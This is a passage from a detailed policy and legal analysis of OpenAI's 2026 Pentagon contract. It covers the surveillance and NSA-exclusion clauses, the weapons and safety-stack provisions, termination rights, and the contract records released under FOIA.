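OpenAI's update quotes the two surveillance clauses after the words "The new language reads". The exclusion of intelligence agencies appears earlier, in the company's own summary, and the update quotes no matching clause. Readers can therefore debate what "intentionally" means in the surveillance ban, but they can't examine the exact terms of the exclusion.

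The Intercept asked OpenAI and several of its staff for specific contract language. Kate Waters, a company spokesperson, replied only with links to Altman's earlier public statements. The Pentagon did not respond to a request for comment. Mulligan had promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the relevant terms, but on Tuesday she told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

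The early reporting also does not give the Pentagon's own position. The official who spoke to Axios about the new language defended the Pentagon's record on surveillance and criticised Anthropic, but the quoted remarks do not mention the exclusion. All the accounts of what the Pentagon affirmed come from OpenAI.

Brad Carson told The Intercept, "I don't believe that provision is in the contract," adding that he said so reluctantly. He pointed out that excluding the NSA or the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency would keep OpenAI's tools from urgent intelligence analysis, including for the war against Iran. He thought it implausible that the Pentagon would agree to that during a war.

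Carson's argument is weaker than it sounds for March 2026, because the Pentagon gave up very little by agreeing that the NSA would not use OpenAI's models. The models were not yet running on the classified networks, and the military was using Claude in the war. The agreement also helped OpenAI calm its staff. The argument gets stronger with time, because President Trump had ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months. The intelligence agencies would soon need a replacement, and OpenAI was an obvious candidate. The Pentagon therefore had as much reason to refuse a permanent ban as it had to accept a pause.

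Alan Rozenshtein said that if OpenAI really was keeping its tools from the NSA, the exclusion would be in the contract and the company would not have to rely on a tweet. He is right about normal practice, but the exclusion could take several forms, some much stronger than others.

The contract might have a clause forbidding use by intelligence agencies. That would be the strongest form of exclusion, and OpenAI could cite the clause if the NSA began using the models. The contract might instead list the offices that may use the system and omit the intelligence agencies. Carson would then be right that no such prohibition exists, and Altman would be right that serving the NSA required a modification. This second possibility fits the public statements fairly well, because a modification would add a customer to the list.

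The weakest form would be an assurance that someone at the Pentagon gave in a call or an email. A court might give it no weight, because written contracts often state that they replace all earlier promises, and federal officials can bind the government only within their own authority. The verb "affirmed" fits all three forms, so the announcement leaves unclear which one OpenAI received.

EFF thought that even a real promise would be inadequate. It argued that confidential deals and technical safeguards have a poor record of restraining surveillance agencies, and that the public needs transparency and enforceable legal limits. That is a fair objection to relying on the exclusion for long. In the short term, though, keeping the NSA off the system would prevent more misuse than most of the wording OpenAI did publish, provided the Pentagon had made a binding agreement to do so.

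### The Cyber Command contract

OpenAI already had a military customer with close ties to the NSA when it made the announcement. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Jack Poulson reported that the company had a $3.5 million contract, active on 2 March, to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command. He called it OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government. The contract was about 75 per cent larger than the $2 million the Pentagon had committed under the better-known 2025 pilot.

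Cyber Command attacks and defends computer networks for the military. Poulson notes that it carried out cyberattacks on Iranian communications to prepare for the war that began on 28 February. Since 2010, the head of Cyber Command has also led the NSA, and the two have neighbouring headquarters at Fort Meade in Maryland. But Cyber Command is a separate organisation, a combatant command that works mostly under Title 10, while the NSA is an intelligence agency.

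The contract does not show that OpenAI's statement about the NSA was false. The public description doesn't mention the NSA, and "training" most naturally means teaching Cyber Command's staff to use an AI product. The description also doesn't identify the product or indicate whether staff used it on a classified network or worked with information about Americans. Poulson's article is the only detailed account of the award.

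The scope of the exclusion depends heavily on what counts as "intelligence". A reader who learned on 2 March that OpenAI was staying away from "intelligence agencies like the NSA" would probably not have guessed that Cyber Command, which has the same leader as the NSA, was paying the company. The 2024 directive gives "cyberspace surveillance and reconnaissance operations" as an example of activities that are not intelligence-related. A Cyber Command team could therefore search foreign networks for information without doing intelligence work under the Pentagon's definitions. Even Mulligan's broad term might not cover that team, though it could still cover the command's own intelligence staff.

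Poulson also raised a possible conflict of interest involving Paul Nakasone, a retired general on OpenAI's board who used to lead both Cyber Command and the NSA. Poulson asked whether OpenAI had taken steps to deal with any real or perceived conflict before it won the contract, and the company did not respond. He offers no evidence that Nakasone influenced the award, but Nakasone's position on the board makes it less likely that OpenAI's leaders were unaware of how closely Cyber Command and the NSA work together.

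The only earlier discussion of the contract that Poulson found was a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis company. He attributes the lack of attention partly to the rules for other transaction agreements, which do not appear on USAspending.gov, the government's main public spending site. In late February the government also began redirecting visitors from the older procurement database to one where they needed an account to see this award.

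The records need to be read carefully, because Poulson found that the official databases still listed two fake $1 subcontracts to OpenAI. A security researcher had inserted them to expose a weakness and had then reported them. Poulson treats the Cyber Command contract as genuine. If a $3.5 million award on an unclassified database could go unnoticed for this long, outsiders would have little chance of noticing a classified modification that added the NSA, unless OpenAI kept its promise to announce one.

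## What stayed in place, and who could enforce the limits?

Apart from the surveillance clauses and the exclusion of the intelligence agencies, OpenAI announced no changes to the February agreement. Five parts of it carried on as before:

- OpenAI would still put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.
- The Pentagon may still use them for "all lawful purposes" that no other clause forbids.
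- The limits on autonomous weapons still depend on existing law and Pentagon policy.
- The Pentagon may still use the models for domestic law enforcement where the Posse Comitatus Act and other law permit it.
- No published clause protects foreigners abroad from surveillance.

The plan for the classified networks went ahead, and on 1 May the Pentagon named OpenAI among eight companies with agreements to deploy AI there. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling details. The agreements allow "lawful operational use", according to The Washington Times (2026), so the general permission had become standard across the eight companies.

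The law-enforcement exception is wider than it sounds. The Insurrection Act lets a president send troops to enforce the law in some emergencies, and other statutes let the military pass information to the police. The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to National Guard troops under a governor's command. Where the exception conflicts with the March ban on domestic surveillance, the ban probably prevails. Troops sent into a city could not use the model to track residents, but they could presumably use it to plan patrols.

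At the all-hands meeting on 27 February, OpenAI's leaders told staff that surveillance of foreigners worried them, but they accepted that governments do it, Goldman reported. The agency exclusion keeps the NSA from using the models for now, but a regional command could still use them to follow people abroad.

### The weapons clause

RANE, a risk-analysis company, pointed out that Altman mentioned no change on autonomous weapons, the other main dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. OpenAI's red line is that its technology must not direct such weapons at all, but the contract forbids the model to "independently direct" them only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control".

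The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last updated in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that the directive sorts weapons largely by the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate "human judgment" over the use of force. A commander might meet that standard by deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the policy seldom requires human control, and that the contract's ban seldom applies.

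A weapon's classification can also change without any change to the weapon itself. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are "semi-autonomous" only because of doctrine and policy.

The clause also says that AI in these systems must pass rigorous testing in realistic environments. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, read this as describing the directive without binding anyone. That may be too strict, since "must" in a contract often creates a duty. But the Pentagon would do the testing and judge the results. According to Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, it has sharply cut back its department-wide work on evaluating major weapons.

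The clause also doesn't cover most of what language models already do in war. US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. OpenAI's contract would allow the same work if a person made the final decision. Toh and Ayoub warn that operators can become too willing to accept a machine's recommendations. When that happens, the person's approval protects less than the contract implies.

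### Who makes the decisions

Altman told staff on 3 March that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether particular military actions were good ideas. "You do not get to make operational decisions," he said, according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. At the same meeting, he said employees did not get to "weigh in" on the strike on Iran or the invasion of Venezuela. According to The Blaze, Altman also said that final decisions rest with Hegseth.

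Users on X claimed, in a note attached to Altman's Monday post, that he had told employees the opposite. That seems unfair, because a company can rule out a category of use without reviewing each mission. A chemical supplier can refuse to sell ingredients for poison gas without having a view on where the army should fight. But several of the contract's limits depend on purpose. Whether a search counts as "intentional" surveillance of an American depends partly on why the analyst ran it, and OpenAI has accepted that it will not second-guess the Pentagon's reasons for an operation.

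### Cloud-only deployment

SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the agreement allows OpenAI's models to run only in "cloud networks". The company won't install them on "edge" devices, such as drones and vehicles that process data on board. Otherwise, a drone carrying its own copy of a model could keep choosing targets after it lost contact with its operators, and OpenAI could neither monitor it nor switch it off. On a central server, the company can at least keep its filters running and replace a model that behaves badly.

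OpenAI went further and argued that its cloud service could not power fully autonomous weapons because they would need edge deployment. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had rejected this reasoning in its own talks and that a source disputed it to The Verge. Large algorithms in the cloud already do much of the identifying, tracking and analysing that comes before a strike. The source added that mass surveillance involves so much data that it is nearly impossible to run outside the cloud, so the cloud-only rule does nothing to prevent it.

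A Pentagon contest shows how a model on a server could become part of a weapon system. In January 2026 the department launched a $100 million competition for technology that directs swarms of drones on a commander's orders. Toh and Ayoub report that one successful team, led by the software company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn voice commands into instructions the drones can read. The model could do this without being on the drones, and it probably would not be "independently" directing them, because a person would give the order.

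### The safety stack

OpenAI's "safety stack" is the set of technical controls around its models. OpenAI trains the models to refuse some requests, and smaller models called classifiers check inputs and outputs and can block them or flag them for review. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over these controls and will not supply models with the "guardrails off". It also says it can update the classifiers and independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines.

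The safety stack is the only protection that can stop a prohibited use before it happens. If an analyst asked for the names and home addresses of everyone at the Denver protest, a well-trained model could refuse and a classifier could alert OpenAI's cleared staff. Tillipman called the stack potentially the most meaningful protection available, at least on paper. In a LinkedIn post that Glover quotes, Katrina Mulligan wrote that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway".

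Classifiers are reliable only for violations that show up in the request or the answer. A classifier usually can't determine whether a name belongs to a U.S. person, whether a location file came from a data broker or a foreign intercept, or whether a court has approved the search. Requests about a foreign arms dealer and an American activist may look almost identical. OpenAI therefore has to choose between a strict filter that blocks legitimate work and annoys its customer and a loose one that lets some surveillance through. A person could resolve the doubtful cases, but only with a security clearance and access to the background information.

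OpenAI also has less control on a classified network than on its own servers. Officials responsible for such a network normally have to approve new software, so OpenAI could update a classifier only as fast as they allowed. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can still keep some control. According to thezvi, Claude Gov had classifiers that could refuse a request or flag it for later analysis, and Anthropic's engineers could monitor queries. He did not know whether the contract guaranteed this or the Pentagon merely allowed it. It is also unclear what OpenAI's contract guarantees, because the company has not published the language behind its "full discretion" and the government blacked out the whole "System Oversight" section in the records it released.

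### If the safety stack blocks a lawful use

The contract lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it has full discretion over software that can refuse requests. These provisions could conflict if, for example, a planner asked for help ranking targets abroad and the model declined, even though military lawyers had approved the operation. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman asked which provision would control and concluded that the answer depends on language OpenAI has not published.

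The published wording slightly favours OpenAI. The Pentagon "may use" the system for any lawful job, but that permission does not promise that the system will do every such job. The permission is also subject to "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could argue that its safety stack is one of them. Mulligan's account of the talks also helps OpenAI. She wrote that the Pentagon's position was "build the model however you want, refuse whatever requests you want", provided OpenAI did not try to govern operations through usage policies.

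The Pentagon would reply that the "protocols" are its own to set, a power that Howard and Versweyveld thought would be hard to deny. It could also argue that it did not pay for a permission that the seller could make meaningless at will. In his January strategy memo, Hegseth tells the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. Tillipman reads those words as covering technical guardrails as well as contract terms. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a disputed contract document that similarly asks for models with "minimal refusal rates".

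The March amendment strengthens OpenAI's position if it blocks surveillance of Americans. The contract now prohibits such surveillance, so a classifier that blocks it enforces the agreement, and the Pentagon would have trouble calling that a breach. OpenAI has no comparable support if it blocks a lawful request about weapons or foreigners.

Presidential policy has since become less favourable to OpenAI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, orders national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. Companies must also be unable to disable or degrade the system, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Arguably, a classifier that refuses a request prevents a use, and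 an update that makes it stricter modifies the system. The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, though agencies can receive waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes this as a threat to companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

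The memorandum instructs officials but does not itself change OpenAI's contract. Officials would have to negotiate a change or use whatever powers the contract already gives them. The memorandum also forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", which gives OpenAI some justification for blocking illegal requests, but none for blocking legal ones. On a broad reading of the memorandum, the president has told the Pentagon to remove OpenAI's "full discretion".

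The two sides would probably settle such a dispute by bargaining. The model would refuse, the Pentagon would complain, and OpenAI would decide whether to loosen the control. Altman told staff he hoped that having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. OpenAI's discretion therefore matters most when its models are clearly better than the alternatives, and the May agreements gave the Pentagon more alternatives.

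### Cleared engineers

OpenAI also promised to send security-cleared engineers to help the government and to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The contract document that The Intercept obtained describes the engineers' work as helping government employees install and use the system, including in "warfighting support settings". An engineer doing that job could notice things a classifier would miss. For example, if a team wanted to connect the model to a database of Americans' phone locations, the engineer might see the connection being built.

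But helping a customer is different from auditing one. The engineers depend on the military for access to the building, the network and the information they need, so a unit can keep them away from a sensitive project. OpenAI has not explained what it means for its researchers to be "in the loop." They can't approve every query, so they presumably review only the samples or flagged cases that the Pentagon lets them see.

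An engineer who sees a violation may be unable to describe it to anyone at OpenAI who lacks the right clearance, including the executives who would decide whether to end the contract. Cleared workers can report suspected crimes to an inspector general, but that channel is better suited to illegal surveillance than to the lawful surveillance that the March clauses were meant to prohibit by contract.

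Anthropic had its own engineers and monitoring on the classified networks, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still lacked basic facts about how the military used Claude. When Bloomberg asked him whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, suggested to The Verge that the vague February wording made it convenient for executives not to know, because they would not have to lie to employees if the Pentagon used the model lawfully without their knowledge.

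### Does the contract hold the Pentagon to today's law?

OpenAI's claim that the contract fixes today's rules in place depends partly on the phrase "applicable law". Mulligan told a user on X that "we intended it to mean" the law at the time of signing, but few lawyers read the published text that way.

Howard and Versweyveld set out the case against it. Courts ordinarily judge conduct by the law in force when it happens, and parties who want an older law to govern can write a "freezing clause", which OpenAI's excerpt lacks. They cite a 1911 case in which the Supreme Court let a railway stop honouring free lifetime passes it had given a couple in 1871, after Congress banned free passes in 1906. They also cite *United States v. Winstar* (1996), in which savings banks had agreed with regulators to comply with all applicable statutes. By the article's account, the Court took that to include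 statutes Congress had not yet passed.

The railway case is weaker support than it looks, because it shows that Congress can forbid something a contract promised. OpenAI's critics fear instead that the government will permit something the contract was supposed to prevent. A customer can generally agree to do less than the law allows, so OpenAI could probably have bound the Pentagon to the stricter rules of February 2026 with clear enough wording. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that a court would enforce even an explicit clause against the government, but the bigger problem is that nobody has seen such wording.

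The only dated reference, to the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, is in the sentence about testing. The ban on independently directing weapons applies wherever Pentagon policy "requires human control", but it doesn't specify which version of the policy. The lawyer Charlie Bullock noted that the Pentagon can change its own policies "whenever it wants". If a new directive required less human involvement, the ban would cover less, and the testing standard might be the only part to stay unchanged.

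The president ordered such a change within about three months of the amendment. NSPM-11 required Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported. In a 12 June letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed revision could weaken procedures that keep weapons within a set area, let operators shut them off and protect them from enemy manipulation. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a finished revision. If it adopts a looser one, OpenAI will have to decide whether to insist on the 2023 version, and no outsider will be able to do so on its behalf.

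This dispute matters less for the March surveillance clauses. They forbid domestic surveillance directly, so a looser statute would not obviously permit it unless a court read "consistent with applicable laws" as limiting the ban.

### Ending the contract

OpenAI wrote that, "as with any contract," it could terminate if the Pentagon broke the terms. But under ordinary federal contracts, Tillipman explains, a contractor in a dispute must typically keep performing and seek relief afterwards, usually money, under the Contract Disputes Act.

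That law does not apply to other transaction agreements. OpenAI's 2025 pilot was one, and the February document amends it, so the classified deal is probably one too. If so, whether OpenAI can terminate for a government breach depends on what it negotiated. It may have a stronger right than an ordinary contractor has, or none. If the agreement doesn't address termination for breach, OpenAI could rely on the general rule that a serious breach frees the other party from performing, but this would be a large risk because a court might not apply that rule to the Pentagon in the way OpenAI expects.

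The details matter as much as the right itself, and Tillipman notes that OpenAI has not disclosed its terms on notice, the time allowed to correct a breach, or disputes. If the Pentagon had thirty days to correct a breach, for example, it could run a prohibited search, stop when OpenAI objected, and keep the contract.

OpenAI could use even a good termination clause only after learning of a violation through its filters or its engineers, and by then the surveillance would already have happened. Clauses that merely repeat existing law are still of some use, because OpenAI could treat a violation of a stranger's Fourth Amendment rights as a breach of its own agreement, although it generally could not sue over the constitutional violation itself. The people under surveillance are not parties to the contract and would probably have no right to enforce it, even if they learned they had been watched.

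The government might also refuse to let a supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude during the Iran campaign, the administration would have used "government powers" to keep the technology until it had a replacement. Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic showed OpenAI how a public break might hurt it. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon could probably let OpenAI go more easily, but a threat to leave would also worry the Pentagon less.

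thezvi, in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*, concluded that the contract terms "ultimately don't matter". In his view the two sides were trusting each other, with OpenAI's engineers and safety stack as a check and Altman ready to withdraw if the Pentagon went too far. He is mostly right about how the arrangement would work from day to day. But withdrawing is much safer for a company that can point to a clause the other side broke, and on domestic surveillance the March amendment gave OpenAI one.

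### The working group and Congress

OpenAI also announced in its 2 March update that the Pentagon planned a working group of leaders from the main AI companies, cloud providers and the department's policy and operations staff. OpenAI said it would take part and expected the group to be an important forum on new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. Neither side appears to have reported a meeting since, so it is unclear whether the group has met.

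As OpenAI described it, the group would hold discussions but have no power to inspect anything or settle disputes. It could still have helped the companies and the Pentagon agree on what "surveillance" means, or on what should happen when a model refuses a lawful order, before either question came up in an operation. But every participant would have been a buyer or a seller. OpenAI did not mention places for Congress, privacy groups or the Pentagon's inspector general.

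Congress could impose limits that don't depend on a supplier's willingness to enforce them. A Senate panel approved draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House Armed Services Committee's version, approved on the day Trump signed NSPM-11, calls for the Pentagon to update its own directive and gives it more freedom over the content than the Senate's version does. The association thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would become law.

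## Was the amendment signed, and what do the released records show?

The March clauses bind the Pentagon only if it signed them, and neither side has publicly confirmed that it did. On 3 March Axios reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the new language but not formally signed it. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) repeated this the same day, and no later report appears to have updated it. The Pentagon probably did sign, but the evidence is indirect.

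### What the two sides have said since March

OpenAI announced the amendment on 2 March, before anyone had signed it. OpenAI wrote that it and the Pentagon had "worked together to add additional language to our agreement" and printed the clauses, but gave no signing date. The past tense makes the work sound finished, but it proves little about whether the amendment was later signed.

On 1 May, the Pentagon announced classified-network agreements with OpenAI and several other companies. Finley and O'Brien (2026), in *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI*, report that OpenAI confirmed this was the same agreement it had announced in early March. Only the new clauses date from March, so "early March" might mean the amended version, but those two words are the article's paraphrase of OpenAI and are weak evidence.

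OpenAI came closest to confirming a signature when spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept in September that the company's restrictions "are also reflected in our signed agreement". He then listed, almost word for word, the three red lines OpenAI had published on 28 February. OpenAI claimed in February that its contract already protected those red lines, so Evans could have said the same thing even if the Pentagon had never signed the amendment.

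Evans also did not mention that the March amendment's clauses ban domestic surveillance whether or not it is "mass", or that they cover purchased data. A spokesperson trying to reassure a sceptical reporter had good reason to mention both. Perhaps Evans was only reusing the company's standard wording.

The lack of any contrary report is better evidence that the Pentagon signed. Senators, reporters and OpenAI staff were watching this contract, and Altman had shown the clauses to employees before the public. If the Pentagon had backed out, someone would probably have leaked it by now. The Pentagon also had little reason to back out in March, when it needed a replacement for Claude and one of its officials was defending the new language to Axios.

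A long delay would have made signing harder, because President Trump's June memorandum against letting companies restrict military AI would have given officials a reason to reopen the March clauses if they were still unsigned.

A signature matters because only officials with specific authority can commit the federal government to a contract. For an other transaction agreement, the type OpenAI signed in 2025, that official is called an agreements officer. Altman negotiated with Emil Michael, and if no authorised official signed afterwards, a court might well treat the March wording as a proposal. OpenAI would then have only the February paragraphs to rely on, and the analyst who wanted the names and addresses of protesters in Denver could probably go ahead.

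Procurement databases don't show whether the amendment was signed. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a public page for the 2025 agreement, shows that an official last changed the record on 31 March 2026, four weeks after Altman's post, but not what they changed. The only differences it lists from the original award are a later end date and a value one dollar higher. A surveillance clause adds nothing to a contract's price, so signing one might not change the page any more than this.

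### The lawsuit

Apart from the excerpts OpenAI published, most of what the public knows about the contract comes from a lawsuit The Intercept brought under the Freedom of Information Act. The act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records and sue if the agency doesn't hand them over. The agency can black out passages that fall under any of nine exemptions, including those for classified information and confidential business information. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the group that had objected to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" in March, helped The Intercept sue. On 8 September 2026, The Intercept reported on more than 400 pages it had obtained.

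The pages cover the 2025 prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and later changes to them. Only OpenAI's contract reflects a deployment on classified networks. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies. No further release appears to have followed.

The records show that the companies could receive test datasets and briefings on military operations and threats. In return, they would brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and where the technology was heading, and join it in tabletop exercises, which are simulated crises that participants talk through. Under the contracts, the companies were also scheduled to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called that a conflict of interest and said independent assessments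 would serve the public better.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told The Intercept that this closeness casts some doubt on the limits the companies say they have placed on the Pentagon. She noted that they talk of firm red lines on autonomous weapons after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". The contract text is less damning. It lists autonomous systems, alongside intelligence analysis and cybersecurity, as an area where refined models might help, and an autonomous system need not be a weapon; it could be a cargo drone that navigates by itself. The briefings might also help OpenAI enforce its limits, since knowing something about the military's missions would make misuse easier to notice.

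None of the contract text that The Intercept quotes concerns surveillance of Americans. The government withheld its descriptions of the newer work, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Confidentiality mainly protects the companies, so OpenAI could presumably agree to the release of anything withheld on its behalf.

### P00003 and "minimal refusal rates"

P00003 is the Pentagon's label for the third change that the awarding office made to OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. It expanded the deal in early 2026. The copy the government released lists the work OpenAI was to deliver, including testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models "designed for national security use cases" that have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government both signed a separate sheet on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed to P00003 that day.

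OpenAI denies that it ever accepted the phrase. Evans told The Intercept that the document appeared to be an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The government's account changed as the reporters asked more questions:

- A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version.
- Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.
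- Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to Michael, suggested that the document might be a draft and spoke of "stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.
- Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.
- Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

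OpenAI's account is probably right. The signatures are on a separate sheet, so they prove only that the two sides signed some version of P00003. A records officer could easily have put the wrong draft with the right signature sheet. Still, The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents, and none of the pages was marked as a draft. The government does not appear to have released the correct version since.

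Bliss's denial is also narrower than Evans's, because only Evans said that OpenAI had never agreed to the phrase. Bliss said that no active contract contained it, which would be true even if OpenAI had signed a version with the phrase on 6 February and the Pentagon had dropped it from the next one.

Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal". Khlaaf thought this probably meant "little or no safeguards", but the Pentagon may only have wanted a model that would do lawful military work. According to The Intercept, the consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. A military planner can't do much with a model like that. However, training a model to be more willing to rank targets could also make it more willing to find protesters' home addresses, unless OpenAI trained it to tell the two apart.

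The dispute therefore bears on OpenAI's safety stack. The company wrote in its February post that it was unwilling to remove "key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. Agreeing to the phrase would have been hard to reconcile with that promise.

P00003 doesn't show whether anyone signed the March amendment, which came more than three weeks later, and it doesn't change what the March clauses prohibit. A contract can ban domestic surveillance and still supply a model that rarely refuses, but the ban then depends more on classifiers and on the analysts' honesty. There is also reason to treat the other records with some caution, because if OpenAI is right, a government lawyer vouched for a rejected draft as a signed contract.

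P00003 also makes the speed of the February agreement less surprising. Altman and Michael needed only about a day to reach a rough framework. But OpenAI had signed an expanded agreement with the Pentagon almost three weeks earlier, and it was probably already preparing models for national security work.

### P00004 and its redactions

P00004, a contract change dated 27 February, extended OpenAI's work to the classified networks. It is the closest publicly available document to the February agreement, but much of it is blacked out. The readable parts include the passage on OpenAI's embedded engineers.

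The document has the same heading about "Mission Models" as P00003, but the government redacted all the text under it, which would show whether OpenAI's objection had changed the definition. The government also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section. Its title could refer to OpenAI's rights over its safety stack or its cleared researchers' access to the system, but it could equally refer to how the Pentagon supervises its own users.

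The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about Google and xAI, so OpenAI may have negotiated one that its rivals did not. This is weak evidence, however, because the government had not yet handed over the other companies' full classified-network documents.

P00004 can't show whether the March clauses took effect, because it is dated three days before Altman announced them. If the two sides later signed the clauses as a separate change, it should have a higher number, probably P00005. The Intercept's articles describe no such document. This is weak evidence that none exists, because an agency usually searches only for records that existed when the search began, and this search may have begun too early. The government also said it had sent at least one wrong document.

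The released pages don't confirm the February wording either. The Intercept quotes no surveillance clause from P00004, so the only source for the wording is the two paragraphs OpenAI published on 28 February. The company probably didn't misquote them, because Pentagon lawyers could have checked them against the original and exposed any mistake.

OpenAI said in February that it could not publish the rest of the contract because it concerned a classified system. The lawsuit shows that this was at most partly true, since the government released some of the text with redactions. The government could probably settle whether the March change was signed by releasing its signature sheet, as it did for P00003. That sheet would presumably contain little more than names, a date and a number.

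### Whether a later agreement replaced the March wording

No later agreement appears to have replaced the March wording. The most likely candidate was the Pentagon's May announcement, which presented the deals as new and did not mention OpenAI's surveillance clauses. But OpenAI said the announcement referred to its existing agreement, which makes a replacement unlikely.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon approved the companies' AI to run at Impact Level 6, which covers secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon did not say when the models would be available or how much it was paying, if anything.

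Finley and O'Brien also describe the terms that one unnamed company accepted in May. A person familiar with that agreement said it called for human oversight of missions in which AI systems act autonomously or semi-autonomously, and required the military to use the tools consistently with constitutional rights and civil liberties. The article compares these terms with OpenAI's earlier assurances, which suggests that they belong to another company. If they were OpenAI's, they would be a worrying sign, because a promise to respect constitutional rights does not clearly cover purchased data.

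Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that on 31 August, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added an OpenAI product to its approved AI tools for unclassified work. This deployment is in addition to the classified one, and it exposes a possible gap in the March clauses. They restrict "the AI system", and OpenAI announced them as part of an agreement about classified networks. Phone locations bought from a data broker need not be classified, so an analyst might be able to load them into the unclassified product. The clauses would apply there only if the same agreement covers both products, or if the Pentagon accepted similar terms for the unclassified one. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether either is true.

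Whether the Pentagon had signed the amendment mattered more by September than it had in March, when analysts had probably not begun to use the system the new clauses covered. In September the Pentagon was poised to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). OpenAI was one of the obvious suppliers to take over that work, and if the Pentagon had not signed the March amendment, OpenAI's models would be doing it under the February wording alone.

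## Has the exclusion of the NSA held?

Nobody appears to have reported that the NSA uses an OpenAI model, or that OpenAI and the Pentagon changed their contract to allow it. But the company and the agency have had a good deal of contact since March 2026, and whether that contact fits the exclusion depends on what "access" to a model means. It could mean any of these:

- **Routine use:** NSA analysts do their daily work with a model that OpenAI runs.
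- **Deployment:** engineers install a copy of the model on the NSA's own classified networks.
- **Testing:** OpenAI lets the NSA examine a model, perhaps before release, to find out how dangerous it is.

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that Pentagon intelligence agencies "like the NSA" would not use its services without a new agreement. That plainly rules out routine use and, almost as plainly, deployment, since there would be little point in installing a model on the NSA's networks if nobody there could use it.

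Testing is harder to classify. An NSA engineer who tries to make a model write malware is literally using it, but OpenAI would be submitting the model for inspection. OpenAI announced the exclusion to calm fears about surveillance, and a test of hacking ability need not involve anyone's emails. The company therefore probably did not mean to exclude testing, though it has not said so.

### Cyber defenders and allied governments

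In April OpenAI demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for computer security work, to about 50 cyber defence staff from across the federal government. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* reports that the audience included officials from national security agencies but doesn't name the agencies. Someone from the NSA may well have attended, because the agency helps to defend government networks, but that would not mean the NSA was using OpenAI's services.

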